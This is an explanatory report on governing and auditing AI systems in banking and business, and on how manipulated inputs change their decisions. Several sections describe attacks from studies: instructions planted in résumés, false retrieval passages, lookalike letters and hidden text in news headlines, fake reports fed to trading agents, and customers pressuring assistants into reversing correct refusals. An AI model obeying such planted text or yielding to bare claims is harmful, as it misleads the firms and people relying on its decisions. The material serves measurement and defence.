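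Even an agent that met this condition would pay the inflated invoice, because the amount is relevant and anyone who had only the invoice would pay £4,800. The bakery needs a record that the supplier did not write, such as its own purchase order or a signed delivery note. Software can compare the invoice with that record and hold the payment if the two differ by more than a few pounds. Some facts have no such record. If the bakery sells mostly for cash, nobody outside it may know its true takings, and the bank would have to send someone to visit, lend less, or charge for the risk.

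## The view that trustworthiness is a matter of governance and audit

Regulators, auditors and risk officers concentrate on who carries out a safeguard and who would notice if it stopped. If a bank decides to visit cash businesses before lending to them, for example, it needs someone to make the visits and someone else to notice if they stop. These groups argue that no measurement of an AI system stays accurate, because vendors release new versions, customers change and programmers edit the surrounding software. They therefore say a firm should base its trust on a named person who answers for the system, independent experts who challenge it, records from which an outsider can reconstruct a decision, and the power to stop the system.

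In October 2026, US regulators were asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether they can audit the agents' decisions, and how they would shut the agents down, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

### How banks manage model risk

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on managing the risks of models. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017, and all three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a comparison of the two versions by the consultancy Patomak, reports that the new guidance keeps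 the main elements, including validation, monitoring and the model inventory.

The new version is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A US bank that followed it would treat the model that estimates the bakery owner's risk of default roughly like this:

1. The bank enters the model in an inventory, with enough information for others to understand its risks.
2. It judges how material the model is, from the amount of lending that depends on it and the importance of its purpose. A more material model gets closer scrutiny.
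3. Before first use, validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data, and the tests that its developers ran.
4. In outcomes analysis, the bank compares the model's predictions with what borrowers actually did.
5. While the model is in use, the bank watches for changes in its products, customers and markets, and adjusts or rebuilds the model if it no longer performs as expected.

Effective challenge applies at every step. It means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get the faults corrected. For example, an analyst who notices that the model handles seasonal income badly lacks independence if her bonus depends on the number of loans approved, and lacks standing if the head of lending can ignore her report.

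A bank that buys its model from a vendor may never see the code or the training data. The agencies still expect the bank to learn how the model works and to compare its results with real outcomes. They also accept a bank using a model before validation is complete if the need is urgent and the bank sets tighter limits or monitors the model more closely. They acknowledge that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

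### What the 2026 revision leaves out

The revised guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it has little legal force. A bank that does not follow it will face no supervisory criticism for that alone, but the agencies can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The agencies also excluded generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing quickly. The guidance would therefore cover a conventional model that estimates the bakery owner's default risk, but not the language model that reads her bank statements. It also does not count simple rule-based software as a model, which leaves out much of the software between the stages, where Dong and colleagues produced wrong approvals by reversing a question or reusing an old answer. Banks have to choose controls for the excluded tools under their general risk practices. *Regulatory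 silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that banks must still govern generative AI.

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the US government's new term for what it previously called artificial intelligence. The framework ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a failure could cause, not to how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

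The framework has four illustrative risk tiers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) gives real-time credit decisions as an example of the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting as an example of the second. A system would probably belong in the top tier if it approved the bakery's loan by itself, and in the second if it helped an officer decide. That difference assumes that the officer's review is real. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that examiners may ask whether the people overseeing a system have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. They may also question whether validating a system once is enough when it changes with each new prompt or vendor update.

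Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what a bank might write down before launch: what the system is for, what it must not do, which data it may use, who owns it, and what would require human review or suspension. But the OCC framework creates no new requirements. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September 2026.

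### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

Firms outside banking can use more general frameworks, such as the voluntary NIST AI Risk Management Framework. It groups its advice under four functions: govern (setting policies and assigning responsibility), map (describing what the system is for and whom it could harm), measure (choosing tests and tracking the results), and manage (dealing with the risks in order of priority).

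ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out requirements for a management system. To comply, a firm must adopt an AI policy, assign roles, assess risks and effects on people, audit its own work and correct the problems it finds. An outside body can then certify the firm.

Neither text sets a minimum accuracy for loan decisions or a maximum attack success rate. The omission is deliberate, because an error rate that is tolerable for sorting complaints would be far too high for refusing credit. A certificate therefore shows that the firm has a process for setting targets and following them up, not that the targets are good, so two certified banks could have very different error rates.

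### What EU law will require, and when

The EU AI Act is binding. As adopted in 2024, it treats systems for recruitment and for assessing the creditworthiness of people, but not companies, as high-risk. If the bakery were in the EU, a system assessing its owner for a loan would be high-risk only if she borrowed in her own name.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 4, in a copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. In the 2024 text, they must also be able to override the output and stop the system.

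Under Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, a high-risk system must be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks to an "appropriate" level, and its performance on these three points must not fluctuate. Where appropriate, developers must address attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Providers, the firms that develop or market these systems, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches.

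"Appropriate" is not a number. Technical standards were supposed to help providers show that they comply, but the standards are late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, gives this delay as one reason for the change. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates:

- For stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment and credit, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
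- For AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises firms not to expect another extension, because the new dates do not depend on when the standards appear. It adds that a system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that launched a lending model in November 2027 could therefore avoid these duties by leaving the design alone, even if a redesign would improve its decisions.

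Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment merely buys time. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for dividing responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. For example, a provider can put a warning on a loan officer's screen, but the bank decides how many files she has to finish that day. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), deployers of high-risk systems must still meet specific requirements on competence and training, although the amendment relaxed the general duty to teach staff about AI.

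### A robustness claim that someone can audit

An auditor cannot do much with the claim that a lending system is "appropriately robust". Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, explain that a robustness claim has to name the system or component, the behaviour it will maintain, the conditions, and the criterion for passing. A bank might claim the following:

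- System: version 4 of the whole lending process.
- Behaviour: it approves less than 5% of the applications that it ought to refuse.
- Conditions: the applicant has overstated her income by up to 30% on one uploaded document.

Evidence for this claim would not show that the process resists prompt injection, or an applicant who forges two documents so that they agree.

With a precise claim, the auditor can also work out how many tests she needs. Suppose she draws test cases at random from those the claim covers, and the process refuses all of them. If it approved 5% of such cases, the chance of n refusals in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. So 59 tests without a failure would support, with 95% confidence, a claim that the process approves fewer than 5% of these cases. For a limit of 1%, she would need 299 tests. By the same calculation, the source check in *DICE*,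 which stopped six wrong approvals out of six, could still miss up to 39% of them. Real attackers do not choose cases at random, so she would also need tests in which someone searches for weak points.

The kind of access an auditor has also limits her conclusions. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish black-box access, which only lets her send requests and see the outputs, from white-box access to the model's internal workings. With "outside-the-box" access, she can also see things such as code, documentation and earlier test results. A bank that rents Jev can show her its own software and records, but unless TypeSafe cooperates, she can test Jev itself only by sending it requests.

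The researchers derived 43 requirements for such audits from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. In 81.2% of the ratings, practitioners agreed or strongly agreed. Their comments led the researchers to add a 44th requirement, on external components and suppliers. The ratings show that practitioners find the list sensible, but the researchers have not yet tested whether audits based on it find more faults.

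### What belongs in the audit record

If the bank refuses the bakery owner and she complains two years later, an auditor needs to know what data the system used and what it did that day. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists, among the framework's considerations, records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions and procedures for suspending a system or reversing harm. Examiners may also consider whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for an adverse action notice, the letter that tells an applicant why a US lender refused her.

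The bank's audit record should include the extracted facts and the exact question, in addition to basics such as the model version and the reasons given. The bank also has to store the model's response, because running the request again may give a different answer, or may be impossible if the vendor has withdrawn the old version. The record must also include later changes to the file so that an auditor can spot a reused approval.

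The stored inputs and output show what the system received and produced, but a listed reason is weaker evidence because it may have had little influence on the score. An insider who can change a decision may also be able to change the record of it, so the bank should keep records where lending staff cannot edit them. If the bank keeps everything, it will hold years of customers' bank statements that it has to protect and eventually delete.

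### What firms report about themselves

There is some evidence that financial firms lack these safeguards, though it is thin. Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026), in *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*, interviewed six people and collected 14 survey responses from banks and consultancies. They asked about AI that helps security teams understand attackers, not AI that grants credit. They found four recurring problems:

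- Employees use public AI tools despite their employer's restrictions.
- Firms adopt AI because a vendor bundled it with other software, not because they have a clear need for it.
- Defenders underestimate what attackers can do.
- Firms do little to monitor their AI for drift, test it against attacks or document it for auditors.

Unapproved tools are a particular problem for the governance view, because a bank cannot assign an owner to a system it does not know about. Eight of the 14 survey respondents said they used AI infrequently because of concerns about interpretability and assurance. Four (28.6%) had directly encountered adversarial risks. Even if the 14 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 55%, so the survey cannot show how common manipulation is.

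Some surveys combine firms' answers into an index of trustworthiness. The research firm IDC produced one, the Trustworthy AI Index, for SAS, which sells analytics and AI software. It measures how far organisations invest in responsible, reliable and ethical practices. Only 40% reached an advanced level or higher, while 78% said they trust AI completely. If both figures describe the same organisations, at least 38% trust AI completely without reaching the advanced level. SAS says that nearly 46% face a "trust dilemma" in which they either underuse reliable systems or rely too much on unproven ones.

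The gap is plausible, but the index does not measure whether decisions were right. A bank with an ethics committee and thorough documentation could score well while lending to the wrong people, and a small firm with a good model could score badly because it has few written policies. Nearly a quarter of organisations said they trusted the results of quantum AI, which few can have tried on real decisions, so their answers may reflect a general attitude more than experience. SAS also benefits from the finding that firms need better governance. In the same article, its chief technology officer recommends combining language models with established quantitative systems, which SAS sells.

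### Complete paperwork and bad decisions

Critics of the governance view object that a bank can follow every procedure and still make bad decisions. Its lending model might have a named owner, a current inventory entry, a favourable validation report and full records, while the program that processes the model's output treats "yes, withhold approval" as "approve". An auditor who checks only that each document exists would miss this error. Staff may also focus on whatever auditors look at, improving the documents without improving the decisions.

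Defenders of this view can point to outcomes analysis, which judges the system by its results rather than its documentation. Suppose the bank makes 1,000 loans, each with a predicted default risk of 5%. It should expect 50 defaults, and if borrowers default independently of each other, the number will usually fall between about 36 and 64. If 80 borrowers default, something is wrong with the model, the process or the bank's assumptions about the economy. If the bank loses £12,000 on each default and gains £1,500 on each repaid loan, the extra 30 defaults leave it 30 × £13,500 = £405,000 worse off than predicted.

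This reply is weaker for lenders than for shops because loan results arrive late, although missed payments give an earlier warning. To learn about the people it refused, a bank could lend to a small random sample of them. If it had estimated their default risk at 15%, it would expect to lose £52,500 on 100 such loans. If their true risk were 5%, it would expect to gain £82,500 and discover that it had been turning away good customers.

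Five forged applications among the 1,000 would add at most five defaults, well within the normal range, so they would not stand out in the total. The records help here because an investigator reading the defaulted borrowers' files might notice that five bank statements share the same unusual layout.

Someone also has to act on the results. A manager whose bonus depends on lending volume may delay acting when defaults rise. The bank can make delay harder by deciding before launch that, for example, 65 defaults among 1,000 loans will suspend automatic approvals, and by giving someone outside the lending department the power to lift the suspension.

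## How far manipulated inputs change business decisions

A bank loses business when it suspends automatic approvals or checks every document. Whether such safeguards are worthwhile depends on how often people tamper with inputs and how often the tampering changes a decision. Researchers can measure this effect by altering one input, keeping everything else the same and comparing the system's answers. They have done this for job applications, document searches and share trading, and the results vary widely.

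### Résumés that praise the candidate

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, asked two language models to rank ten invented résumés for an IT support job from best to worst. They then added one sentence to one résumé, without adding any qualifications. The sentence either described the candidate as "exceptionally well-qualified" or instructed the model to rank the candidate above everyone else whatever the résumé contained.

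In one pool, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In the other, five had five years and five had ten. The table shows the average number of places the candidate gained over 100 rounds and, in brackets, the share of attempts that moved the candidate up.

| Candidate with the added sentence | Model | Descriptive | Instructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) |
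| One of ten equals | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| Less experienced, mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) |
| Less experienced, mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |
| More experienced, mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) |
| More experienced, mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) |

The effect depended heavily on the model. A sentence of plain praise moved an average candidate almost to the top of DeepSeek-V3.2's list but barely changed her position on GPT-4o-mini's.

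When all ten candidates are equally good, the added sentence is unfair to the other nine, who each lose about half a place on average, but it does the employer little harm. The mixed pool is more worrying. Baxi and colleagues write that a weaker candidate can "occasionally" overtake a stronger one, but their figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 suggest that this was normal when the sentence was an instruction. The five less experienced candidates can't have an average rank worse than 8, so a gain of 6.5 places puts the manipulator at 1.5 or better on average, where she would usually be ahead of nearly everyone with twice her experience.

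The gains shrank as more candidates added the sentence, and approached zero once about 80% had done so. Much of this decline is arithmetic, so it doesn't show that the model became harder to influence. If k of ten equal candidates add the sentence and the model puts them all at the top, they gain an average of (10 − k)/2 places each, which is 4.5 places for one candidate, 1 for eight and none for ten. Honest candidates also have a reason to add the sentence, because someone who leaves it out when the other nine include it could come last.

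The experiment used one job and one résumé template, and measured quality only by years of experience. Newer models have since replaced the two it tested. Baxi and colleagues did not model a shortlist or a recruiter who reads the résumés, so their results show that a ranking can be distorted, but not how many people get jobs this way.

### False passages and one-sided reading

An employee who asks a company assistant about lending policy gets an answer based on the documents the system finds. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) tested what happens when some of those documents are wrong. Two models first answered 100 general-knowledge questions without documents. GPT-4o got 74 right and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B got 49. They then answered the same questions again with three passages supplied for each. The table shows how many of the originally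 correct answers turned wrong.

| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Accuracy over all 100 questions also fell as the share of false passages rose. But the first row of the table shows that most of the loss occurred even without false passages. GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 correct answers when all three passages came from Wikipedia, and 42 when all three were false. Only the difference of 14 answers, or 19% of the 74, can be attributed to the false passages. Yigit-Sert suggests that the automatic search often returned incomplete or slightly irrelevant text. A firm that counted all 42 lost answers as successful attacks would overstate the attacker's effect threefold, and might overlook a poor search tool that did more harm.

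False passages also made wrong answers sound more certain. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive). Wrong answers based on three false passages scored 1.6 points higher on average than wrong answers based on clean passages. Since the scale stops at 2, the wrong answers from clean passages averaged at most 0.4, so most of them were hedged. A loan officer might be less likely to question an assertive answer.

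These were general-knowledge questions that the models could already answer. A model has no such prior information about a bank's own rule on seasonal income, so it has less basis for rejecting a false page about that rule. However, the test gave the false passages directly to the model. A real attacker would first have to get a page into the document store and make sure the search found it.

Someone who chooses what an AI system reads can influence its decisions without writing anything false. In *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, Usman (2026) gave a small model, Llama 3.2-3B, 50 ordinary posts about office and remote work and had it recommend a company policy. With a balanced selection, it recommended remote work in all 50 trials. When 40 posts favoured the office and 10 were neutral, it recommended a hybrid policy in 34 of 50 trials. Changing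 only the order of the posts made no significant difference. Another small model, Gemma 4, recommended a hybrid policy in every trial.

Usman then tested seven families of open models on six related decisions, such as whether to invest in offices and where to recruit. Each decision had three options on a scale from office to remote. Between runs with posts favouring the office and runs with posts favouring remote work, decisions differed by an average of 0.83 steps in the most easily influenced family and 0.09 in the least. On one question, a model gave more remote-friendly answers after the pro-office posts than after the pro-remote ones. In three versions of OpenAI's more capable GPT-5.6, run inside the company's Codex agent, no effect on any single decision remained significant after correction for the number of tests. However, with only 20 pairs of runs per decision, the study could easily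 have missed a moderate effect.

Whether these shifts are errors is debatable. A system that reads 40 arguments for the office should favour offices somewhat more, and none of the six questions had a right answer. The harm arises when the firm mistakes a one-sided selection for a representative one. For example, if a property company sponsored the news service that a firm's assistant reads, every article could be accurate and the recommendation could still suit the property company.

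A firm can test for this with little effort. Usman showed each model five posts favouring one side, then five favouring the other, and compared the decisions. In three model families held back for the final test, this identified 9 of the 13 cases in which a longer one-sided selection had a substantial effect, and raised no false alarms. A positive result is therefore worth acting on, but a negative result does not prove that a model is safe, because the test missed the other four cases.

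### News that trading systems read

Trading studies, unlike hiring studies, can measure the effect of manipulated inputs in money. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a simulated trading system that combined a price forecast with a language model's analysis of headlines. Starting with $1 million and ten large US shares, it earned 19.2% over 14 months. The researchers then altered the headlines about one share on one day and reran the whole period, repeating this for each combination of share and day that had news.

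Two attacks changed headlines in ways that a human reader would not see. One replaced letters in the company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, so that the system no longer linked the headline to the share. The other added hidden text about losses and layoffs. With FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, the altered names broke the link for 99.1% of headlines and lowered the final return by an average of 3.7 percentage points, or about $37,000. The effect ranged from a fall of 17.7 points to a rise of 4.6 points. Hidden text lowered the return by an average of 3.2 points.

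It is surprising that one bad day costs so much. Rizvani and colleagues explain that a changed trade alters how much money is available for later trades, so its effects spread through the following months. But the effects of any small change, even a harmless one, would spread in the same way. They compared each altered run only with the original, not with runs with harmless changes of a similar size, so it is unclear how much of the average loss is due to the attack and how much to an unusually good original run.

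The effect again depended heavily on the language model. With OpenAI's o3, the altered names moved the final return by only 0.5 percentage points on average, up or down, compared with 2.0 for GPT-5 and 4.5 for FinBERT. But o3 also earned less on unaltered news, 16.8% compared with 19.2% for FinBERT. On these figures, an investor who switched from FinBERT to o3 would earn 2.4 points less without an attack and save about 3.2 points if one occurred. The switch would pay off only if the chance of an attacked day during the 14 months were above about three in four.

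An attacker can also publish false news openly. In October 2026, *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested a simple trading agent based on GPT-4o-mini, which decided whether to buy, sell or hold each of 15 US shares. Made-up information changed the decision in 62% of runs, compared with 14% for planted instructions. Without an attack, the decision stayed the same in all 150 repeat runs. Choi and colleagues found a similar gap between false data and planted instructions in office tasks. However, more than half of the planted instructions in *DecisionRobust* worked on Jev, so a firm can't assume that its own system will ignore them.

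Two short reports, one about an arrested chief executive and one about a finance chief who resigned after admitting to inflated revenue, changed the decision for all 15 shares every time. The wording mattered more than the claim. In a small test on one share, removing either the named source or the sign of urgency from the report of the arrest cut its success rate from 100% to zero. The agent responded to features that genuine breaking news also has, so a filter that blocked reports with those features would hide real events too.

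The effect also depended on what the agent already planned to do. A fake panel of market indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have done nothing, but only 12% when it was about to buy, because the real indicators supported buying. Baxi and colleagues likewise found that praise helped most when candidates were similar. Weak manipulation seems to work mainly on close decisions, but a strong false claim, such as a made-up arrest, can overturn a clear one.

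More capable models were only partly safer. The five strongest attacks succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item labelled as adversarial, but changed its decision in 46% of runs when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines. Real attackers don't label their attacks, so a test that does can make a model look much safer than it is.

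Despite these high success rates, simulated investors with $10,000 ended up an average of $30 better off after a single false report meant to make the agent buy, and $125 better off after one meant to make it sell. Repeating the false reports for two months had larger effects. Accounts pushed into buying gained an average of $1,309, most of it from one share, but also had deeper temporary losses. Accounts pushed into selling lost an average of $309. Wang and Saxena conclude that the attacker controls the decision and the market determines whether it makes or loses money.

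### Borrowers and fraudsters who learn the rule

Job candidates compete for a fixed number of places, so a trick gives each of them less advantage as more of them use it. A bank that lends to everyone above a cut-off lacks this protection, because if a hundred applicants learn how to get above it, all hundred can get loans.

Suppose the bank gives a lot of weight to an applicant's average account balance over three months. Of 1,000 approved borrowers, 900 have the balance naturally and a default risk of 5%. The other 100 have borrowed from relatives to raise their balance, and their true risk is 15%. With the bakery loan's figures, the bank gains an average of £825 on each of the 900 and loses £525 on each of the 100:

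900 × £825 − 100 × £525 = £690,000

Without the 100, the bank would have earned £742,500. It should expect 60 defaults instead of 50, but 60 is within the normal range of about 36 to 64, so the bank may not notice the problem from one year's results.

The bank could respond by requiring a higher balance, but some honest bakers would then fall short. If the new requirement kept out all 100 manipulators and also 64 honest bakers, the bank would lose 64 × £825 = £52,800 in profit to avoid a loss of £52,500. It would be no better off, and it would have unfairly refused 64 people. Manipulators can also borrow a little more from their relatives to meet the new requirement, whereas an honest applicant with a small balance may have nobody to ask.

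Applicants can respond to a rule without cheating. If the bakery's owner pays off her overdraft because she knows the bank will look at it, both her score and her ability to repay improve. If her cousin lends her £5,000 for a week, only her score improves. The bank can look for the difference in its repayment records. If defaults are more common among people whose balance rose shortly before they applied than among others with the same score, the balance has become a poorer guide to risk. The bank could then use information that is harder to change temporarily, such as two years of supplier payments.

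Fraudsters adapt faster than the businesses they target because they learn sooner whether an attempt worked. Suppose a shop's software automatically refunds claims under £50 and sends larger ones to an employee. A fraudster who claims £49 twenty times receives £980 without anyone reviewing his claims. He knows within hours which claims succeeded, while the shop may take months to notice, or never notice. Hu and colleagues found this kind of feedback valuable when they used Jev's answers to improve their attacks.

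The problem can get worse when the shop trains its fraud model on its own data. If it labels only the frauds it caught as fraud, the £49 claims enter the training data as honest refunds, and the model learns that small claims are safe. The shop can avoid this by checking a random sample of small claims, including those that look normal.

### Customers who argue back

Some attempts to change a decision happen in conversation. Suppose a shop's AI assistant correctly refuses a refund, and the customer insists, says he is a lawyer or claims that a manager has agreed. If he offers no new evidence, the assistant should keep to its decision. But it should also correct a decision when a customer shows that it was wrong.

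A useful test therefore counts both the right decisions that become wrong and the wrong ones that become right. Suppose an assistant makes 200 refund decisions and gets 180 right. Customers then object to all 200 without giving any new facts. If the assistant reverses 27 of its right decisions and corrects 12 of its wrong ones, it ends with 165 right, and its accuracy falls from 90% to 82.5%. In practice, customers mostly contest refusals, so the resulting errors will mostly be refunds that the shop should not have paid.

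Repeated attempts increase the risk. If an assistant wrongly gives in to 15% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it gives in at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56%. The attempts may not be independent, because an assistant that has already refused four times might be more likely to refuse again, or a long conversation full of the customer's arguments might make it more likely to give in. A shop can find out by testing whole conversations instead of single messages.

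Two experiments from 2026 indicate how persuasive bare claims can be, although neither involved a customer arguing over several turns. Hu and colleagues found that an invalid argument usually changed Jev's answer. In the trading experiment, text that claimed authority over the agent succeeded in 23% of runs, more than any other kind of order.

Wang and Saxena also let several trading agents debate before deciding. The false reports changed 74.5% of decisions, compared with 28.5% when the agents worked one after another. Discussion can apparently spread a false claim as well as correct it. A shop could limit the damage by checking a claim such as "the manager agreed" against its records, so that the customer's insistence doesn't affect the answer.

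### Why a success rate is not an error rate

The attack success rate answers the question of what happens *if* someone attacks. To find out how many decisions go wrong, a firm also needs to know how often people attack. With N decisions, an attacked share p and a success rate s, the expected number of wrong decisions caused by attacks is:

N × p × s

If a bank makes 10,000 decisions, 1% of them are attacked and 40% of the attacks succeed, the attacks cause 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.40 = 40 wrong decisions. That is 0.4% of all decisions, a hundredth of the attacks' success rate. This assumes that the system would otherwise have decided all the attacked cases correctly. The table shows how the number of wrong decisions changes with the share of decisions attacked and the success rate.

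| Share of decisions attacked | 14% succeed | 40% succeed | 62% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 4 | 6.2 |
| 1% | 14 | 40 | 62 |
| 5% | 70 | 200 | 310 |

Wang and Saxena measured the success rates in the outer columns, for orders and for false information. These rates differ by a factor of about four, while the attacked shares differ by a factor of fifty. A bank that has measured the success rate of attacks to the nearest percentage point but doesn't know how often they occur still knows very little about its losses.

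Forty wrong decisions may still be the most expensive ones the bank makes. If the bank also gets 3% of the other 9,900 decisions wrong by accident, at an average cost of £2,000, those 297 errors cost £594,000. If each of the 40 successful attackers borrows £20,000 and repays nothing, the bank loses £800,000. Attackers choose their cases, and they have no reason to seek a small loan when the same forged statement would get them a large one.

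Other successful attacks are almost harmless. On the bakery loan, the bank breaks even at a default risk of 11.1%. If a flattering letter wins approval for an applicant with a 12% risk, the bank loses £120 on average. If a forged statement wins approval for an applicant with a 40% risk, the average loss is £3,900. Both count equally towards the success rate. Weak manipulation works mainly on close decisions, so a test with many close cases will produce a high success rate made up largely of errors that lose the bank little money.

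Studies also define success differently. Wang and Saxena counted any change in the agent's action or in the number of shares, whether or not the original decision was correct. Baxi and colleagues counted any rise in the ranking, so moving a candidate from ninth place to eighth counts as a success even if the candidate still doesn't get an interview. Before comparing such figures, a firm should ask how many of the changes would have altered what it did.

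Attacks can also cause many errors at once, a danger that the average loss per decision does not capture. A bank can budget for the losses from forty forged loan applications spread over a year, but one false headline can reach every trading agent that reads the same news. In the simulations by Wang and Saxena, each deceived agent placed orders worth about $16,000. A thousand agents with the same settings would place about $16 million of orders within moments of each other, which could move the price of a thinly traded share.

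### Cases outside the laboratory

People do falsify information to influence business decisions. In April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press and reported explosions at the White House. According to Wang and Saxena, the US stock market lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes another case, in which the people behind a false report about the property company Farmland Partners had bet beforehand that its share price would fall. Baxi and colleagues note that some job applicants now hide white text in their résumés to influence screening software.

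Trading systems also appear to be exposed. Rizvani and colleagues examined three trading platforms and found that none properly cleaned the web text it took in. Of the 27 financial technology workers they surveyed, 24 considered it somewhat or very realistic that manipulated news could cause an AI system to make a wrong trade. These answers show that practitioners take the risk seriously, but not that they have seen it happen. In a small survey by Karaosman and colleagues, a few respondents did report direct experience of adversarial risks.

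These sources are weak evidence of how often manipulation changes AI-supported decisions in firms. The market cases involved false news aimed at investors in general, and the report about white text does not include the number of applicants who got interviews because of it. None of the sources gives both the number of attacks on a firm's system and the number of decisions the system made.

A shortage of public cases would not mean that the problem is small. A successfully forged loan application looks like an honest one, and if the borrower defaults, the bank may record an ordinary bad debt. A firm that discovers an attack has reasons to keep quiet, since publicity could embarrass it and show others what works.

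### What field data would settle the question

A bank could measure the size of the problem by checking the important facts in a random sample of past applications against sources the applicants did not control, such as tax records or their employers. The sample has to include applications that raised no suspicion, because the bank would learn nothing about the forgeries its fraud software missed if it examined only the applications the software had flagged.

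Suppose a bank checks 2,000 applications and finds 20 with altered figures. The estimated share is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 1.5%. The bank can correct the figures in those 20 applications and run them through the same version of the system again. If the decision changes in 8 cases, the manipulation succeeded 40% of the time. With only 20 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 65%, so several banks would have to pool their results to get a more precise figure. The re-run also requires the old model version or a close substitute, and several repetitions if the model's answers vary.

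Employers could measure how far hidden text in résumés changes who gets an interview. Software can compare the text a screening system extracts from each résumé with the text visible on the page, and count the résumés that contain hidden sentences. The employer can then remove those sentences, rank the candidates again and see whether anyone gains or loses an interview. An investment firm could similarly keep every news item its system reads, mark those that later prove false and rerun its decisions without them.

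To estimate financial losses from these counts, firms would have to record what each changed decision cost and whether an employee stopped it before it took effect. They could publish the total numbers of decisions, altered inputs and changed outcomes, along with the resulting loss, without revealing the attackers' methods. These totals would still be too low, because some forgeries would also deceive the person checking them.

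## Whether human reviewers catch manipulated recommendations

Firms promise human review more often than any other safeguard, and the EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems. If an attacker manipulates a model's recommendation on a loan, the loan officer can still stop the attack by rejecting the recommendation. But she usually sees reasons along with the recommendation, and the attacker may be able to manipulate those too.

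### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested whether people trust an AI's wrong answers less than its right ones when both come with a persuasive explanation. They recruited 205 adults from a US university and an online work platform. Each participant saw 40 exam-style questions, each with the AI's answer and a short explanation written by a language model, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. The AI's answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. The researchers varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout of the explanations, and discarded the least convincing ones, as a competent attacker would.

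Their main measure is the trust miscalibration gap:

ΔT(q, s) = T(wrong answer to q, explained in style s) − T(right answer to q)

Here q is the question, s is the style of explanation, and T is the average trust rating. A strongly negative gap means people distrust wrong answers, as they should. A gap of zero means they trust wrong answers as much as right ones.

In about 65% of ratings, participants said that their trust came mainly from the explanation. In those cases, average trust was nearly the same for wrong answers (4.53) as for right ones (4.59). When participants said they had relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

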